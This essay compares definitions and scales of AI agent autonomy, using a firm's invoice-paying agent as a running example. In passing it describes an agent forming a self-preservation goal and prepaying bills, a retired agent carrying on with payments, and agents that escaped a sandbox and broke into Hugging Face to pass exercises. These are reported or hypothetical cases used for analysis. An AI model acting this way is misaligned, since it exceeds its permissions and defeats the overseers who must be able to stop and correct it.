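A cup is an object, but it becomes an agent while it holds someone's coffee, because it then serves that person's goal. A motivation is a desire or preference that leads an agent to generate goals, as greed might produce the goal of robbing a bank. The invoice agent would not be autonomous in this sense if all its goals came from the firm rather than from its own motivations.

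*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, from 2026, defines autonomy as the absence of an operative mandate. A mandate is a record, created by the principal's own act, of what the agent may do on the principal's behalf, and the principal can revoke it. With *J* for the mandate:

J = ∅: the agent is autonomous

J ≠ ∅: the agent is delegated

Where an agent's goals come from doesn't matter here. If one agent builds another and keeps no authority over it, the new agent is autonomous from its first step, even if its builder chose all its goals.

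This definition draws attention to agents that nobody is in charge of. If the firm formally retires its invoice agent but forgets to switch it off or close its bank login, and the agent goes on paying invoices, it has become autonomous under this definition, though it is no more skilful than before. The definition identifies a real problem, but the possible loss still depends on what the login allows the agent to do.

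### Does autonomy come in degrees?

In *Autonomy*, a short paper separate from their similarly titled one with Munroe, Luck and d'Inverno argue that an agent in theory either has autonomy or lacks it, and that people who measure degrees of autonomy are really measuring independence, which does come in degrees. A shopkeeper who can't do her own accounts depends on an accountant, but she still decides what her business is for. Similarly, an agent that generates its own goals is still autonomous if it needs help with one of them.

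The reply is that safety decisions need a measure of autonomy that has degrees. The firm has to choose a payment limit and decide how often to check the payments. Every invoice agent that takes its goals from the firm would count as "not autonomous", whether it handles £500 or £500,000, so that label can't help with either choice.

Luck and d'Inverno accept much of this. They recommend independence as a practical approximation to autonomy because it can be measured, and they warn that autonomy in the strong sense could be very dangerous in a system controlling tanks or missiles. The remaining dispute is largely over which property should be called autonomy.

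Generating goals is probably also a matter of degree, a possibility that Luck and colleagues mention in a parenthesis and set aside. *Defining AI Agents*, the 2026 compendium, includes a scale of "volition" by Chiappetta and Mahari that runs from 0, for a system that acts only when prompted, to 4, for one that sustains self-directed activity across different contexts. The invoice agent might score 2 if it writes to a supplier for a missing order number without being told to. If the score rose after a model upgrade, the firm would learn that the agent was starting more things by itself, which is worth knowing even if its permissions haven't changed.

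### Agents that form their own goals

An agent with its own goals seems hard to fit into the three-part description, because responsibility covers only the tasks that somebody assigns. For example, the invoice agent might form a goal that nobody assigned, such as keeping itself running, and begin paying the software supplier's bills months in advance.

The description still covers the agent in part, because the agent's permissions, its abilities and the barriers around it determine which actions it can take. The worst-case figure is already based on the agent attempting the most harmful of these actions, so it is the same whether the agent's aim comes from a fraudster, a misread instruction or the agent itself.

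If an agent has its own goals, the firm will find it harder to estimate how likely each kind of harm is. An ordinary agent's duties are a rough guide to what it will try to do, but they are a poor guide for an agent with other aims. The agent is also harder to stop. An ordinary agent will normally have nothing left to do once the firm withdraws all its tasks, but an agent with its own goals could carry on, so the firm would have to remove its access as well.

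Telling the two kinds of agent apart can be difficult. Luck and d'Inverno describe a factory robot with three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. When its power runs low, "hunger" leads it to generate the goal of recharging. But they define "achievement" as fixing tyres to cars on a production line, which is presumably the job the factory acquired it for. If the designers had called fixing tyres a goal instead of a motivation, that part of the robot's behaviour would be ordinary agency, even though the robot would do the same thing.

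The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 raise the same difficulty. OpenAI gave them the exercises, and they came up with the break-in as a way to pass them. The break-in could be described as the agents' own goal or as a step towards an assigned one. Either way, the same skills and the same flaws in the sandbox made it possible.

### Scales with a single level

Scales turn the idea of freedom from intervention into something an organisation can apply. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels are five roles for the user:

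| Level | The user's role | How the invoice agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk runs the payments and asks the agent for help with particular invoices |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the invoices, and she can take over its share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks the clerk for advice, such as which suppliers to pay first |
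| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck or a payment needs her approval |
| 5 | Observer | The clerk can read the log and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise intervene |

Feng and colleagues claim that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability and surroundings. A very capable agent ranks low on the scale if it has to consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy.

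The claim is right about what developers can choose, but the proposed method for measuring autonomy partly measures skill. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, the testers add help typical of level 4, then level 3, and so on until it succeeds. Suppose the required rate is 95% of invoices matched correctly. A new model that scores 96% alone gets level 5, while an older one that scores 90% alone and 95% with a clerk's approvals gets level 4, even if both have the same design. The method does detect design when a capable agent fails the first round because it stops and waits for a person. But the firm would want to know whether a low level reflects a cautious design or a weak model, and the level alone doesn't show this.

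The definition of "user" also causes difficulty because it includes other AI agents. An invoice agent that asks a treasury agent before every payment would have a low level of autonomy even though no person sees the payments.

#### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would run its own private tests and, if the agent passed, issue a certificate that other developers and agents could read. The body might be a government institute, a non-profit such as METR or a company.

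A firm could use certificates when it connects agents from different suppliers. Agents that are all at level 1 will wait for instructions, while agents that are all at level 5 may communicate so little that nobody can easily steer or audit them. The renewal rule is also useful because a change to the agent's technical specification or surroundings can invalidate its certificate. A model upgrade would therefore prompt a new review even if the developer expected the level to stay the same.

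The certificate would still give little information about the size of a possible loss. It limits how independently the agent works, but an agent at level 4 may ask for approval to pay £50 or £50,000. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a level 4 agent carries similar risks to a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to do what the level 5 agent does alone.

#### A level within a profile

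Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale adapts the levels used for automated driving. At A.0 the system acts only as its principal dictates. At A.1 it performs a single task by itself, and at A.2 it performs several, with the principal ready to take over. At A.3 it performs most tasks by itself, with the principal's input on critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

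This scale combines how much an agent does with how closely people supervise it. The unsupervised calculator agent would probably be rated A.1 because it performs only one task, although it has high autonomy under Feng and colleagues' definition.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on autonomy and three other dimensions, which are efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They give the same autonomy level, A.3, to AlphaGo, which plays Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with tools. The autonomy level alone doesn't show that the two differ in efficacy. AlphaGo gets 1 out of 5 because it can affect only a game, and Claude gets 3.

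Efficacy comes from a grid that combines the agent's degree of influence with the type of environment:

| Influence | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In a "mediated" environment the agent affects the real world only through people, and in a "physical" one it handles tangible objects. The invoice agent fits neither description, because a bank transfer is real and sometimes irreversible, but no person has to carry it out and no object moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the grid gives only initial guidance, and suggest that speed and reversibility, which would both matter a great deal for payments, could improve it.

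#### Current definitions and measures

According to *Defining AI Agents*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines autonomy as an agent's ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. It distinguishes four levels:

- With no-action autonomy, the system recommends and a person decides whether to act.
- With low-action autonomy, the system proposes an action and proceeds only if a person approves.
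- With medium-action autonomy, the system acts unless a person stops it.
- With high-action autonomy, the system acts without any human involvement.

The compendium also lists a scale by Morris and colleagues, which describes the AI's role, from tool to agent, instead of the user's. They attach typical risks to their levels, such as loss of writing skills at the lowest and mass job losses near the top. These risks concern society as a whole, so the firm could learn little from them about the risks to its bank account.

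One measure in *Defining AI Agents* is the human intervention rate, the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in, for example to approve an action or reverse it. If the clerk corrects 8 of the agent's 400 invoices in March and 2 of 400 in June, the rate falls from 2% to 0.5%. The agent may have improved, or the clerk may have stopped looking closely. To find out which, the firm could have someone else examine a sample of June's payments.

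### Testing the accounts

Suppose two invoice agents do the same work. All their ordinary invoices are below £500, a clerk checks both agents every evening, and each can make 40 payments a day. They differ only in the per-payment limit the bank enforces, which is £500 for the first and £5,000 for the second. The first can lose at most £20,000 in a day and the second £200,000.

When the £5,000 limit is only an instruction, the older and newer models from the worst-case calculation have the same duties, supervision and permissions. But the newer model could lose £2,000,000 in a day, compared with £200,000 for the older one, because it has the skill to make larger payments.

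| Account of autonomy | Tells different permissions apart? | Tells different skill apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from intervention | no | no |
| Generating one's own goals | no | no |
| Control over decisions | yes | no |
| Relation to a party and a task | yes | yes |
| Absence of a mandate | no | no |
| Five user roles | no | no |
| OECD's four levels | no | no |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy level | no | no |
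| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's whole profile | perhaps | perhaps |
| Responsibility, authorisation and capability | yes | yes |

Barber and Martin's approach distinguishes the agents in the first pair if somebody asks who would decide on a £3,000 payment, since only one could make it alone. Castelfranchi and Falcone's approach can distinguish the agents in both pairs, but only if the assessor asks about the forbidden payments as well as the agent's ordinary work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile might distinguish them by efficacy, though its bands are broad enough that both agents in a pair could fall into the same one.

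Some accounts that fail the test come with documents that would pass it. Under the mandate definition, all four agents are delegated, but their mandates record the scope of their authority, so anyone who read the first pair's mandates could find the two limits. An autonomy certificate applies to one particular model, so the second pair's certificates would distinguish them by their specifications, though not by their level.

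The test favours the three-part division because it varies two of the three parts. A third pair of agents would favour the scales. If both had the same duties, permissions and skill, but the clerk approved every payment by one and never looked at the other, only an account that includes oversight could distinguish them. The user roles and the OECD's levels capture this difference well, but the worst-case calculation has to add oversight as a separate factor.

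### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control people cede to an agent, the more risks arise. It uses five levels of autonomy. At the first, the model's output has no effect on how the program runs. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it chooses which tools to use and how. At the fourth, it decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

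They examined statements about agents in research, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the claimed benefits and risks under 14 values. They concluded that more autonomy increases the risks to safety, privacy and security, but could help or harm some other values, such as efficiency. Their most specific argument is about security. At the first four levels, developers control the code available to the agent, so they can block certain actions, such as any communication with outsiders. But an agent that writes new code may create a breach the developers didn't foresee.

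Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the mistake. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and they recommend semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

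The evidence is what people say about agents, so it can show which harms are plausible but not how often they occur at each level. The general rule also has exceptions, such as Inagaki and Sheridan's automatic brakes, which prevent more of the accidents they target than a warning does.

#### Which part carries the argument?

The argument depends mostly on authorisation and its enforcement, less on capability, and little on responsibility. Responsibility matters least because the argument is mostly about harmful actions, and an agent can take one without having a broad duty. Capability matters more, because an agent that can write code can do things that nobody listed in advance. But Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so skill alone isn't enough. In one of their examples, an agent could drain a bank account because somebody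 connected it to the account to make purchases. That agent needs access to the money but doesn't need to write any code. The missile alarm is a different case, because oversight prevented the harm there.

Their table of levels is looser than their definition because it counts any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous. Coding agents such as Claude Code do this every day, so fully autonomous agents are already in wide use according to the table. A coding agent confined to a secure sandbox isn't fully autonomous under the definition, however much code it writes. *Defining AI Agents* says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Anyone drafting a ban on fully autonomous agents would need to specify which meaning of the term applies.

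#### The strongest reply

A critic can accept that enforced limits are essential but deny that human control is also necessary. Feng and colleagues think careful development of a level 5 agent may be justified in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world. They also suggest that people can make the results worse, for instance when the material is too complex for them to follow. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, an automatic check caught far more of them than the human testers did. If the same were true of payments, a firm that replaced a tired clerk with an automatic check would reduce its risk even though it gave up human control.

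Mitchell and colleagues could answer that they never objected to an agent in a closed environment, because it stays within predefined constraints. That is fair under their definition, but it limits their objection to agents that nobody has effectively confined, and leaves open how much a person should supervise a confined one.

They could also answer that confinement fails. OpenAI believed its sandbox was sound before its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues worked when they wrote the paper. This is the better answer, because the critic's case depends on the barriers holding. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are also robustly aligned and significantly limited.

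The case for never letting an agent run code without enforced limits is therefore strong. The broader claim that each step up in autonomy adds risk is weaker, because a step may change the agent's skill, its access or its supervision, and these affect risk differently. An agent that can only read the ledger could run unsupervised for a month and do less damage than a closely supervised agent could with a single £50,000 payment.

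### Where a single level works better

A single level is much easier to communicate than a full list of the agent's permissions and abilities, which would take longer to read and might be out of date by the following week. To use the OECD's scale, people mainly need to know what happens if the human does nothing. Under low-action autonomy the payment waits, and under medium-action autonomy it goes out. A new clerk can understand that in a minute and know what she has to do.

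Regulators can also base rules on levels of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their levels for agents from the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for road vehicles, which run from no automation to full automation. They suggest that a system at A.1 may need only periodic review, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. A regulator can impose such a rule on thousands of firms without seeing each firm's payment limits.

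A firm can meet such a rule too easily. Suppose the law requires continuous monitoring of any agent that pays suppliers without human approval. A firm could add an "approve all" button, have the clerk press it every morning, and move its agent down from high-action to low-action autonomy. The agent could have access to the same money as before, and the clerk would see no more of the invoices. A regulator could make this harder by adding a condition that doesn't depend on the autonomy level, such as a bank-enforced cap on an agent's daily payments.
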